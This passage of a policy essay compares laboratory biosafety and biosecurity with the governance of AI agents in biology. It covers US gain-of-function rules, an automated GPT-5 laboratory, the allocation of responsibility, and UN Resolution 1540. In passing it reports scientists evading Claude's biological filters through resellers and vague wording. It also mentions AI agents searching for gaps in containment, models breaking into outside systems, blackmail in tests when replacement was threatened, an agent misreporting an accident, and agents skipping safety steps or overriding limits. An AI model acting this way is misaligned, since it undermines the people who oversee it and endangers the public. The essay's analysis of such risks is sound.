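The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, followed by a meeting of all members from 14 to 16 December and a review conference in 2027. The chair wants the conference to be able to put the decisions into effect immediately, since some might otherwise have to wait until the next one in 2032. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that the process could implode if members don't agree.

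Some delegates have privately wondered whether to pursue stronger controls through another forum if the talks fail, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. Using the Protocol might help with investigations of biological attacks, but it would do little about cases 2 and 4 because it bans only use in war.

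## Biosafety and biosecurity as a pattern for AI harm

Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens have long guarded against mistakes (biosafety) as well as theft and attack (biosecurity). Their practices are a useful model for controlling AI harm, whether or not anyone intends it.

### What each discipline does

Biosafety begins with containment. Fans keep the air pressure lower in contaminated rooms than in clean ones, so air flows inwards, and fine filters catch particles before the air leaves the building. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for safer automated laboratories, adds procedures to these barriers, such as compulsory decontamination and self-cleaning by robots between experiments.

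Training and reporting address risks that the barriers don't stop. The latest edition of the main American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, recommends recording near misses as well as accidents, according to Tradeline, which covers research building planning. A glove that tears before anyone touches the culture harms nobody, but the tear may show where the next accident will happen.

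Biosecurity relies more on judging people than biosafety does. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual*, which builds on the federal one, lists staff vetting, ongoing reliability checks, cybersecurity and control of materials. Laboratories lock their freezers, limit who may enter and keep inventories of what they hold, where it is and who is responsible for it. The manual traces much of the concern about biosecurity to the October 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

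In the manual's example of a biosecurity assessment, each scenario combines an item, an adversary and an action. The assessors consider the motive, means and opportunity of insiders and outsiders. A biosafety assessment doesn't need an adversary, because something like a leaking valve can cause harm on its own.

Much of biosafety and biosecurity practice is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the only US program in either field with enforceable federal penalties is the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain pathogens and toxins.

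### The Sverdlovsk leak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, downwind of the laboratory. Livestock died along the same line in villages up to 50 km away.

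Ken Alibek, once second in command of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the cause was a missing filter. By his account, a technician removed the filter because it was clogged and left a note, but nobody copied the note into the official log, and the next shift started the machines without a filter.

The laboratory had a hostile purpose, preparing anthrax for weapons, but nobody had decided to release spores over the city. By Alibek's account, there was no thief or saboteur whom a background check could have caught. A new filter would have prevented the deaths, and a logbook entry might have too. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992.

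### GovAI's argument for more biosafety

In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), the research institute GovAI argued that work on AI and biology has focused too heavily on deliberate misuse. It asked policymakers and researchers to pay more attention to accidents and errors.

Two other publications from 2026 support the complaint. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites interviews with 130 people from universities, government and industry, 76% of whom called AI misuse in biology an urgent concern, but it gives no comparable figure for accidents. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum on AI agents that operate biological software, singles out malicious actors when it introduces the biosecurity risks.

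GovAI observes that laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm, in weapons programmes as well as honest research. It adds that AI makes advanced biological work easier and brings more people into it, which may raise the total risk of accidents. It also notes that AI may spread the work to "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers with no biosafety capacity. These actors have benign or ambiguous intent, but they handle dangerous materials outside or at the edge of the usual rules.

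Newcomers could cause a disproportionate share of serious releases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 established laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a serious release in a year, or one release a year on average. If 500 newcomers join them, each with a 1% chance, the average rises to six. Better equipment and AI advice could reduce these risks, but even if they halved the risk at every laboratory, the average would be three releases a year, still more than before the newcomers joined.

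GovAI doesn't claim that accidents are worse than attacks. It describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious, and misuse as rarer but often more severe, and it wants biosafety to be the foundation for measures against weapons rather than a replacement for them. It has four priorities:

1. Users would need biosafety certificates or similar assurances to get access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities, and to other controlled tools.
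2. A central registry would collect incidents and near misses in work that combines AI and biology.
3. Insurers, grant-makers and investors would take biosafety standards into account before committing money.
4. Self-driving laboratories, where AI runs experiments with little or no human participation, would get standards for physical containment, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

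Most of this concerns people who use AI. The fourth proposal comes closest to addressing cases 2 and 4, because a stop condition can halt an experiment that no person chose.

### Working scientists who got round the safeguards

A month later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases that show how hard it is to judge ambiguous intent. In these cases, scientists used the company's Claude models for research that could also support biological weapons.

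In one case, a safety filter blocked a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a reseller platform that hid its customers' locations and sent questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

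In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which mostly helped with clerical tasks. A third researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

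Anthropic describes these people as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." CBS News was less careful in its headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026).

Some of the evasion is weak evidence of a bad purpose. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in the countries concerned, so a scientist there has to hide their location even to ask about a harmless experiment. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Dodging the biological filters and disguising a toxin are stronger evidence, though a scientist might do either out of impatience or to protect unpublished work.

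Even if the scientist answers honestly, they might not know what their work is for. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose accounts and institutions it has checked.

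These scientists fit only part of GovAI's grey zone. Their intent is ambiguous, but at least one had access to a high-containment laboratory, which few hobbyists have. A biosafety certificate would depend on something an inspector can check, whether the laboratory can do the work without a leak, so a well-equipped weapons laboratory might pass.

### Shared measures and conflicts

In *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology traces the accidental and deliberate routes to harm, from the first idea to the release of a pathogen. Batalis explains that some safeguards work on only one route. Police intelligence may stop an attacker but not a spill, and better biosafety training won't help with an attacker who ignores it. Controls on dangerous materials help with both routes. So does preparation for outbreaks, since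 a vaccine works however the disease got out.

A locked door is the simplest measure that serves both biosafety and biosecurity, because it keeps out untrained students as well as thieves. GovAI adds that safety training and near-miss reports make it easier to notice people working outside the rules.

Inventories are less useful for microbes than for chemicals, in both biosafety and biosecurity. UNC-Chapel Hill's manual says an exact count may be impractical because microbes reproduce, and suggests making a named person accountable for the stock. Someone could also take a drop from a vial without changing the number of vials.

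The aims of biosafety and biosecurity conflict over what a sign on a laboratory door should include. A biosafety sign normally names the pathogen, its hazards and the responsible investigator. This helps firefighters choose protective gear, but it also helps thieves find the pathogen. Institutions can find compromises, but the UNC-Chapel Hill manual puts the health of staff and the surrounding environment first unless the law requires a biosecurity programme.

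Incident reporting creates a subtler conflict between biosafety and biosecurity. Batalis suggests no-fault reporting systems so that people report failures and near-accidents without fear of blame. But biosecurity also needs reports about suspicious colleagues, which may lead to an investigation. A technician who expects that reporting a missing vial will bring in the police may keep searching the freezer instead of telling anyone.

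Publication raises the problem on a larger scale, because both other laboratories and attackers can learn from a detailed account of a failure. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries in its five cases, partly because naming the scientists could endanger them. As a result, biosafety officers can't tell whether one of the laboratories is theirs.

### AI agents compared with pathogens and insiders

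A pathogen escapes through a failure such as a torn glove or a missing filter, and it doesn't look for another way out if the glove holds. An insider who wants to steal it does plan, and may wait for a night when the guard is ill, but also has a work history and a fear of prison. An AI agent can look for a way around an obstacle as the insider does, without wanting to hurt anyone. Unlike the insider, it has no career to lose and can run in many copies.

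**Containment** carries over well to AI because it works even when no one knows why something might escape. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have happened if it had kept the test environments off the internet as intended. But unlike the particles an air filter stops, an AI agent may search for gaps in its barrier, so engineers have to test for that and retest when a stronger model arrives.

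Isolation also interferes more with the use of AI agents. A virologist can still study a virus in a sealed cabinet, but an AI agent that orders supplies has to reach the suppliers. The practical place for a barrier is therefore often where an instruction becomes a physical act. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) prioritizes screening, audit and reliable human override there. For example, if the pesticide company's automated laboratory had stopped for human approval of any batch above 500 g, the 20 kg batch would have had to wait, whatever the AI agent's reasons.

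Such limits cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. A weight limit, for example, would not catch 100 g of something far more poisonous. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise notes that the software keeping laboratory robots within safe bounds can't protect against a hazard missing from its model of the laboratory.

**Incident reporting** may even work better with automated equipment, because it can log every step, while a technician can hide a needle prick. *Safe-SDL* notes that such logs fit well with the audit trails biological laboratories already have to keep. The record should come from the equipment rather than the AI agent, whose account of an accident can be wrong, as the Replit tool's was.

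No-fault reporting would matter here too, because monitoring can already add to a company's liability under export law. Companies will report few near misses to a registry if each report is also an admission of fault.

**Access control** carries over in part. An operator can restrict an AI agent more tightly than a person, for instance by letting it read one database for one hour. But access control depends on whoever has permission using it properly. In case 2, the AI agent causes harm with permissions its operator meant it to have, and in case 3 a stranger uses those permissions through hidden instructions.

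Suppliers of synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous order even when no human intends harm, if they check the sequence as well as the customer. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers that verify both, according to the Congressional Research Service. If an honest laboratory's AI agent orders something dangerous, the customer check will find nothing wrong, but the sequence check can still catch the order because it examines the DNA.

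**Inventories** should be easier to keep for AI agents than for microbes. Both multiply, but each copy of an agent in ordinary commercial use runs on an account that someone set up and someone pays for. A yearly list of those accounts, with a person's name beside each, would reveal many of the forgotten agents in case 4, but not any that ran on stolen or unregistered computers.

**Staff training** relies on people remembering a rule and understanding why it exists. An AI agent can lose the rule, as Summer Yue's agent probably did, or treat a precaution as a delay. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an AI scientist that skips laboratory safety tests and goes straight to animals because that is more efficient. Tired researchers skip precautions too, which is why laboratories use equipment to control air pressure instead of relying on anyone's memory. Important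 rules for an AI agent should likewise be enforced by equipment that the agent can't change.

**Vetting** uses a person's past to predict what they will do, and it assumes that the person will be much the same after passing the check. That assumption mostly fails for AI agents. An operator can replace the model behind an agent in minutes, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did repeatedly, and the next model may behave differently. Tests are an alternative to background checks, but a good result may not predict behaviour at work, as Anthropic's blackmail experiments suggested.

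**Punishment** fails more completely. Batalis notes that attackers may give up on a biological weapon if they expect investigators to identify them. An AI agent has no liberty or money to lose. The nearest equivalent is a threat to shut it down, but in those experiments a threat of replacement helped provoke the blackmail. If the agent still has an operator or developer, fines can make them more careful.

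### Whether safety and security are merging anyway

Some readers will object that AI developers have already stopped separating safety from security, so borrowing the distinction from biology would be a step backwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in one document. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 also groups them together. The terms themselves are also being mixed up. In describing an OpenAI competition to defeat ChatGPT's safeguards, the Congressional Research Service calls them "biosafety guards", although in a laboratory, barriers against hostile users would be biosecurity.

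Biosafety and biosecurity overlap. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) groups both under "biological risk management" and allows one officer to handle both. Its definition of an accident includes theft or misuse that results from negligence.

Controls meant to stop deliberate misuse can also fail without an attacker. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, until April 2026. The gap was in the developer's own system, and nobody had to defeat anything to get through it. The missing filter in Sverdlovsk was a similar failure.

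The objection is right that one team can run both kinds of control and one registry can record both kinds of failure, but that doesn't mean one kind of control can replace the other. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* argues for separate controls because a physical interlock on a robot can't stop a model from disclosing a dangerous protocol. Separate controls also prevent a laboratory from presenting its rules against robot collisions as a complete biosecurity policy.

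The same confusion could arise with AI agents. OpenAI's competition offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. If nobody wins, that is some evidence that hostile users will struggle to get help with a weapon, but no evidence about what an AI agent will order for an honest pesticide company.

Case 3 needs both kinds of control. If a stranger hides an instruction in a supplier's email, a filter on incoming messages may block it before the laboratory's AI agent reads it. If the filter misses the instruction, a limit on batch size can still stop the machine.

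## The principal investigator when an AI agent runs the experiments

American rules on risky biology make one scientist, the principal investigator, responsible for noticing that an experiment has become dangerous and for stopping it. A batch limit or an air filter works without anyone's attention, but the principal investigator can fulfill this duty only by knowing what the laboratory is doing. AI agents make that harder because they can design experiments faster than anyone can read them.

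### From the 2012 policy to the 2026 ban

The US government adopted a policy on dual-use research in the life sciences in 2012, after a dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. A 2014 policy added duties for universities and other research institutions, and guidance in 2017 covered work that could create pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the government combined these in a single policy. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The government issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, which uses a general test of risk instead of lists of what needs oversight. It gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. The National Institutes of Health told scientists in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that suspect projects would stay paused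 until the agency set its own requirements.

### What the policy asks of an investigator

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger properties. The policy calls this research dangerous, and bars federal funding for it, when it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven results and could also seriously harm society, for instance by overwhelming hospitals or closing farmers' export markets. The seven results include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it escape vaccines, drugs or tests, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

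A broader category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that experts think have a non-trivial likelihood of producing one of these results. Agencies can fund such a project only after an independent panel has checked that it doesn't fall under the ban.

The investigator's duties follow the life of a project:

1. Before applying for federal money, the investigator decides whether the project falls into either category and attests to the answer in writing.
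2. If it may, the investigator and a review committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the proposal, they also write a plan of safeguards.
3. Once the work begins, the investigator must "continuously evaluate" it.
4. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator halts it immediately and notifies the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

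An investigator who fails to recognise and report "unanticipated" dangerous research may lose current funding and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. The institution risks the same penalties, because agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. The independent panel may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which investigators reported no dangerous research.

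The definition covers results that nobody sought, like the Australian mousepox strain, and the penalty for missing one doesn't depend on bad intentions. In this respect the policy suits AI agents better than the American catch-all export controls, which usually depend on what the exporter knows.

The duties, however, all fall on people and organisations. The principal investigator is a "senior or key person". A proposal must name its "key personnel", the individuals who contribute to the project's science in a substantive and measurable way. An AI agent that designs every experiment contributes that much, but it isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, so an investigator could reasonably leave it out. The investigator must tell the funding agency if a key researcher leaves, but the rule on key personnel doesn't require an update if the laboratory replaces the model that plans its experiments,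 even though the new model may behave very differently.

The model's developer has no duties under the policy unless it receives federal life-science money itself. The same is true of a company that rents out an automated laboratory, although the investigator must oversee the staff of collaborating partners.

### Designs that exist only on a computer

The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, even when a scientist uses software to design new forms of a pathogen, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such a design in the laboratory and the result would fall into either category. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

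In an ordinary laboratory, moving from a design on a computer to a physical experiment takes time and involves several people, who read the design, order the DNA and book the equipment. An AI agent connected to an automated laboratory can do the same in seconds, so the policy may begin to apply to the work when no person is present.

The written attestation also requires an investigator who plans to make "whichever variants the AI agent recommends" to classify designs that don't exist yet. To attest truthfully, the investigator would have to either set firm limits on what the agent may recommend or acknowledge that the project is potentially dangerous.

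### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's automated laboratory

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an example of this kind of work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Over six months, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, designed experiments, and an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria.

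The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the test protein by 40%, from the best published figure of $698 per gram to $422. The best mixtures also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

People chose the goal and the protein. They wrote the robots' instructions, fixed the layout of each plate (a tray of 384 wells) and decided which ingredients were available and in what volumes. Within those limits, GPT-5 chose the mixtures, interpreted the results and planned the next round. It also proposed more than 20 new ingredients, and the team bought those they could find for sale.

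The paper lists 52 authors. Eight of them prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies and did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. The list of contributions doesn't mention anyone approving individual mixtures before the robots made them. Software checked the designs instead, rejecting any that the laboratory couldn't carry out. So many failed that the team had GPT-5 produce twice the number needed.

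Two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed were fundamentally flawed, and the team discovered this only after running them. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars. In the other, GPT-5 had overridden the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, which pushed the total volume over the limit. The software had no rule against this, so the team added one. Both errors were harmless, but the second shows how an AI agent can pursue its goal in ways that the limits people have set don't rule out.

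For the first three rounds, a second language model acting as a "principal investigator" graded the designs. Its grades didn't clearly predict which mixtures would do well, and costs kept falling after the team stopped using the grades. The model graded scientific quality, not danger, so the result is only weak evidence about AI safety reviewers. It does suggest that assigning a model the role of investigator isn't enough to give it the judgement the role requires.

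The savings can't all be attributed to GPT-5. In the fourth round, it gained internet access and a copy of the paper reporting the $698 record, just after people had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the results cover one protein in one system, and that improving the protocols and handling the ingredients still required people.

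The 2026 policy wouldn't have restricted this project, because the test protein is a harmless fluorescent marker and the two companies paid for the work. But a university could use the same arrangement for federally funded work on a virus. The government has also said it will explore rules for privately funded research.

### What still needs human hands

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* (2026), a position paper, finds AI agents increasingly good at planning long projects and coordinating robots. The agents still struggle with manual skills that scientists learn by practice, interpreting ambiguous physical signs, and open-ended troubleshooting.

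Much of the remaining human work is routine and manual. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes technicians who load plates, open packages, replace pipette tips and clear faults while a robot does the measuring. King led the work on Adam, a robot that made discoveries about yeast in the 2000s by running its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Automated laboratories have improved a lot since then, but a fault that a person would fix without thinking can still stop one.

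For now, these weaknesses also serve as a safeguard. GPT-5 could use only ingredients that people had put in the machine, so a person had some say over every substance it worked with. But a technician who loads labelled bottles can't tell what their contents will do in thousands of combinations, and this safeguard will weaken as robots take over the loading.

### 3,000 hours of review

Suppose a scientist wanted to read every one of the 36,000 designs before the laboratory ran it, and took five minutes over each:

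36,000 × 5 minutes = 180,000 minutes = 3,000 hours

The reading would take 75 working weeks of 40 hours. To keep up with a six-month project, the laboratory would need about three people reading full-time. A large company could afford them, but a principal investigator who also teaches and writes grant applications could not do the reading alone.

Reviewing whole plates rather than individual mixtures would take much less time, roughly 48 hours for the project's 580 or so plates at five minutes each. But a plate held up to 78 different mixtures, so a reviewer would have less than four seconds per mixture on the fullest plates.

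Random checks also save time, but they are poor at finding rare dangers. If ten of the 36,000 designs were dangerous and the scientist read a random 1% of the full set, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

The policy doesn't explain how often an investigator must check the work to "continuously evaluate" it. The duty applies to the research as a whole, and nobody expects an investigator to watch a student perform every step. The institution's committee reviews approved high-risk projects at least once a year, so "continuously" must mean much more often than that. In many laboratories a weekly meeting would probably be enough, because staff who see something alarming between meetings can tell the investigator right away.

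A weekly meeting is less adequate when an AI agent gets through about 1,400 mixtures between meetings and has no instruction to raise the alarm. The 24-hour deadline makes this worse because, read literally, the duty to halt begins when the research may meet the definition, which could be hours or days before the investigator finds out. A regulator would probably start the 24 hours when the investigator learned of the result, but the penalty for failing to recognise dangerous work discourages investigators from leaving results unread.

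Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, predicts that researchers will start the day by reviewing what their AI agents did overnight and adjusting their direction. Reviewing the work afterwards would suit a search for a cheaper protein, where a mistake would waste some chemicals. But if the agents made a dangerous strain of a pathogen overnight, it would already be in the incubator before the researcher checked.

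Alternatively, the investigator could review goals and limits before the work starts, for example by specifying which strains the AI agent may use, which properties it may not change and which results must stop the machines. Spending an eight-hour day checking these rules before each of six rounds would take 48 hours, and the rules would apply to every experiment. But they can have gaps, like the one that led to GPT-5's overfilled plate.

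King also opposes requiring human approval for every machine action, because it may slow science without making it more reliable. He would vary oversight according to the system's record, the uncertainty, and how bad and how reversible an error would be, with hazardous or irreversible steps requiring a person's permission. He cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, especially at making decisions. Those studies measured task performance, not the ability to catch a rare disaster, but they give reason not to assume that another person's approval adds safety.

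A laboratory can combine these approaches. If software checked all 36,000 designs against the limits and sent the most worrying 1% to a scientist, who spent half an hour on each, the reading would take 180 hours, or about seven hours a week. An investigator could manage that, and it would arguably satisfy the duty to evaluate continuously, but it would depend heavily on the software correctly identifying the most worrying designs.

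Another AI model could do this sorting, but *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, a 2026 paper on applications to research oversight committees, warns that AI may leave out critical details or misclassify how virulent or toxic a biological agent is. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, is more optimistic. It proposes automated checks for low-risk studies that follow a template and human committees for sensitive ones. But it also calls meaningful human review at high volume a key design challenge and raises the concern that reviewers will trust the machine too readily.

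### Who answers for a result nobody wanted

Suppose a university scientist with federal funding wants a cheaper vaccine against a cattle virus. The scientist tells an AI agent to find a variant that grows faster. Over a weekend, the agent runs 2,000 small cultures in a commercial automated laboratory and finds a faster-growing variant that also infects pigs. The results are in the log, but nobody reads them until Monday.

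This is an example of case 2. If the new variant could do serious damage to farming, the research has produced a forbidden result. The scientist must halt the research and report it, and could face penalties for failing to recognise the result.

Making the scientist answerable for everything would fit the policy best. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend a position of this kind in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. They write mainly about authorship and misconduct such as invented data, but their reasoning also applies to experiments with a dangerous virus. They argue that an AI agent can cause things to happen but can't bear responsibility, because it doesn't understand or care about moral duties. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, we may blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise. They say scientists should likewise treat an AI agent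 like a student who will make mistakes and needs criticism.

They raise a good objection to their own view, which is that we don't usually hold principal investigators fully responsible for the misdeeds of their students or staff. They reply that otherwise no one would be responsible, which they consider indefensible. But this shows only that somebody must be responsible, not that it should always be the scientist, since the developer or the laboratory's owner could be held responsible instead.

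Their discussion of recklessness is more useful for deciding how much to blame the scientist. They think using AI without reviewing its output counts as recklessness, which can support a finding of research misconduct under US rules even without intent. By that standard, a scientist who set no limits and ignored the log for a month was reckless, but one who had forbidden changes to the virus's host range and read the results first thing on Monday probably was not. They admit that clear guidance is still needed to distinguish reckless from merely negligent use of AI agents.

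King thinks it too simple to blame the scientist who presses the final button. In his view, responsibility should follow four things: control over the action, knowledge of the risk or the ability to foresee it, the capacity to prevent the harm, and formal duties. Applied to the cattle virus, these tests point to several parties:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
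| Scientist | The goal, the starting virus and the limits | Ruled out variants that infect new species |
| University | Permission to use the system | Required weekend monitoring |
| Developer | The model's training and testing | Measured and disclosed how often it oversteps limits |
| Laboratory operator | The machines | Paused the run when an unexpected result appeared |

Who is to blame for the harm depends on the facts. The developer deserves much of the blame if it knew that its model often ignored limits and did not disclose this, as does the laboratory's owner if its alarm was broken. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* expects existing law to handle most such questions, since institutions already answer for negligent staff and manufacturers for faulty products. It proposes using detailed records to distinguish mistakes in designing an experiment from mistakes in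 carrying it out.

When responsibility is shared, each party may assume another is watching. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* warns that accountability becomes diffuse when AI agents act across institutions. King proposes drawing up a "responsibility map" before the system starts. The map states who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors it, who can suspend it and who reports incidents, so it would have shown on Friday that nobody was on duty for the weekend.

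But a university can't impose its map on other companies. It could refuse to hire a laboratory that won't promise to stop and call when certain results appear, but it has less bargaining power over a large AI developer, and the 2026 policy doesn't help. The scientist and the university would therefore still bear nearly all the risk of federal penalties, even if an ethicist would spread the blame more widely.

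The third position is that nobody may be responsible. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (*Hastings Center Report*, 2026), Hosseini, Murad and Resnik apply the philosophical idea of a responsibility gap to laboratories. In their view, people wouldn't be fully responsible for an AI system's errors if they lacked training, didn't know the system's limitations or couldn't understand its results. They compare researchers who rely too much on AI with drivers who fall asleep while the car steers.

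In the cattle virus example, ignorance is a weak excuse for a scientist who chose to use the AI agent without learning how it fails. If the scientist, the developer and the laboratory were all careful, perhaps no one deserves blame, but the scientist still has a duty to stop the work and report it.

Hosseini and Resnik, two of the essay's three authors, also wrote the later paper that holds scientists accountable. The positions are compatible because the essay treats the gap as something to close. It suggests making one member of each research team an "AI guarantor", who takes responsibility for the AI-assisted work. This could help with the cattle virus if the guarantor was on call that weekend and could stop the machines. A guarantor without the time, information and authority to intervene would be what King calls an illusion of accountability, and a convenient person to punish.

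Funding agencies could address part of the problem in their guidance, without changing the policy's definition of dangerous research. They could ask investigators to list their AI agents alongside the key personnel, report any change of model, and show that the equipment stops automatically when a forbidden result appears. They could also specify when the 24 hours begin. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a tracking number so that scientists can trace errors to the system that made them. They point out that someone would then have to decide when an AI agent that keeps receiving updates has become a different one.

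## Non-State actors and due diligence in international law

A university can discipline its own scientists but has no authority over a data centre abroad. When an AI agent causes harm across a border, the victims' government has to raise it with the government of the country the harm came from. International law has two models of what that government should have done. Resolution 1540 requires it to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from individuals and groups that don't act for a State. Due diligence requires it to take reasonable measures against serious harm to other countries, and applies to far more than weapons.

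### Three duties under Resolution 1540

The weapons treaties bind only the governments that join them, and they contain little on private groups. In 2004 the UN Security Council dealt with both problems by acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on every State. According to Chatham House, it could do so because it treated the spread of these weapons as a threat to international peace, as it had in a 1992 declaration. The Arms Control Association compares the approach to a 2001 resolution that required all countries to pass counter-terrorism laws.

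The UN Security Council imposed three main duties on governments:

1. They must not support non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit any non-State actor from doing these things, "in particular for terrorist purposes", or from helping or paying someone else to do them.
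3. They must control the weapons and related materials at home through inventories, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

The third duty requires governments to make sure that dangerous materials stay counted and locked up. Its wording doesn't mention non-State actors, so it applies whether the danger comes from a thief, a careless employee or an AI agent.

### Whether an AI agent is an "entity"

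Resolution 1540 (2004) defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that the term includes more than terrorists. A private pesticide company can be a non-State actor even if it only intends to kill beetles. If its AI agent makes something that counts as a chemical weapon, the resolution covers the company regardless of the agent's legal status.

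The word "entity" matters more in case 4, where the company has closed and its AI agent keeps working. The resolution doesn't define the word, and its definition of a non-State actor doesn't require a purpose or legal personality. An abandoned AI agent doesn't act under any State's authority, so on a literal reading it might qualify as a non-State actor.

The rest of the resolution makes that reading unlikely. It requires governments to prohibit non-State actors from making weapons, acting as accomplices or financing others. Such laws suit people and organisations, which can obey them and be punished for breaking them. Treating AI agents as entities could also give governments an excuse. If a ministry's AI agent ordered ingredients for nerve gas against its instructions, the ministry could claim that the agent had acted without lawful authority and was therefore a non-State actor.

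The literal reading would add one useful duty. Governments must not support non-State actors that try to acquire these weapons, so a State-owned data centre would have to stop running an abandoned AI agent that kept ordering the ingredients. But governments must already control the ingredients under the third duty, no matter who or what places the order.

An AI system is more likely to be a "means of delivery". The resolution uses this term for missiles, rockets and "other unmanned systems" that can deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and are "specially designed for such use". Punzi (2024) concludes in *New technologies and AI* that an autonomous AI system qualifies if someone designed it to deliver such a weapon. That could cover a drone built to find a crowd and spray it with poison. It wouldn't cover a farm's AI agent that loaded the wrong chemical into an ordinary crop-spraying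 drone, because nobody designed either as a weapon. The definition depends on what the designer intended, so it is of little use in cases 2 and 4.

### Proposals to extend the resolution to AI

Punzi wants the Security Council to widen the resolution to explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of these weapons because, in Punzi's view, it seems to leave out dual-use technology. But the resolution's definition of "related materials" includes equipment and technology that "could be used" to make the weapons or their means of delivery, if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers them. A government could therefore bring automated laboratories or certain AI models within the resolution by adding them to its own list, though neighbouring countries could leave them off theirs.

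Punzi also suggests that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, for instance by spreading propaganda that undermines democracy. Including such propaganda would extend a resolution about three kinds of weapon to political speech, which governments would find much harder to agree on.

In an article on AI and Resolution 1540, the non-proliferation researcher Hyuk Kim writes that licensing officials weigh an item's potential as a weapon, its destination, its end use and its end user, and that AI makes the first three less informative. When the US government tried in 2020 to control some software for analysing maps and aerial images, companies objected that the proposed criteria merely described a common method of image recognition. A buyer can also retrain a model for a new purpose with little data, as researchers did when they adapted a daytime surveillance system to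 work at night. A buyer who uses the cloud may not need to import anything.

Only the end user is left to judge, and Kim warns that doing so could shift the resolution's focus from terrorists to rival States, because governments disagree about which buyers are dangerous.

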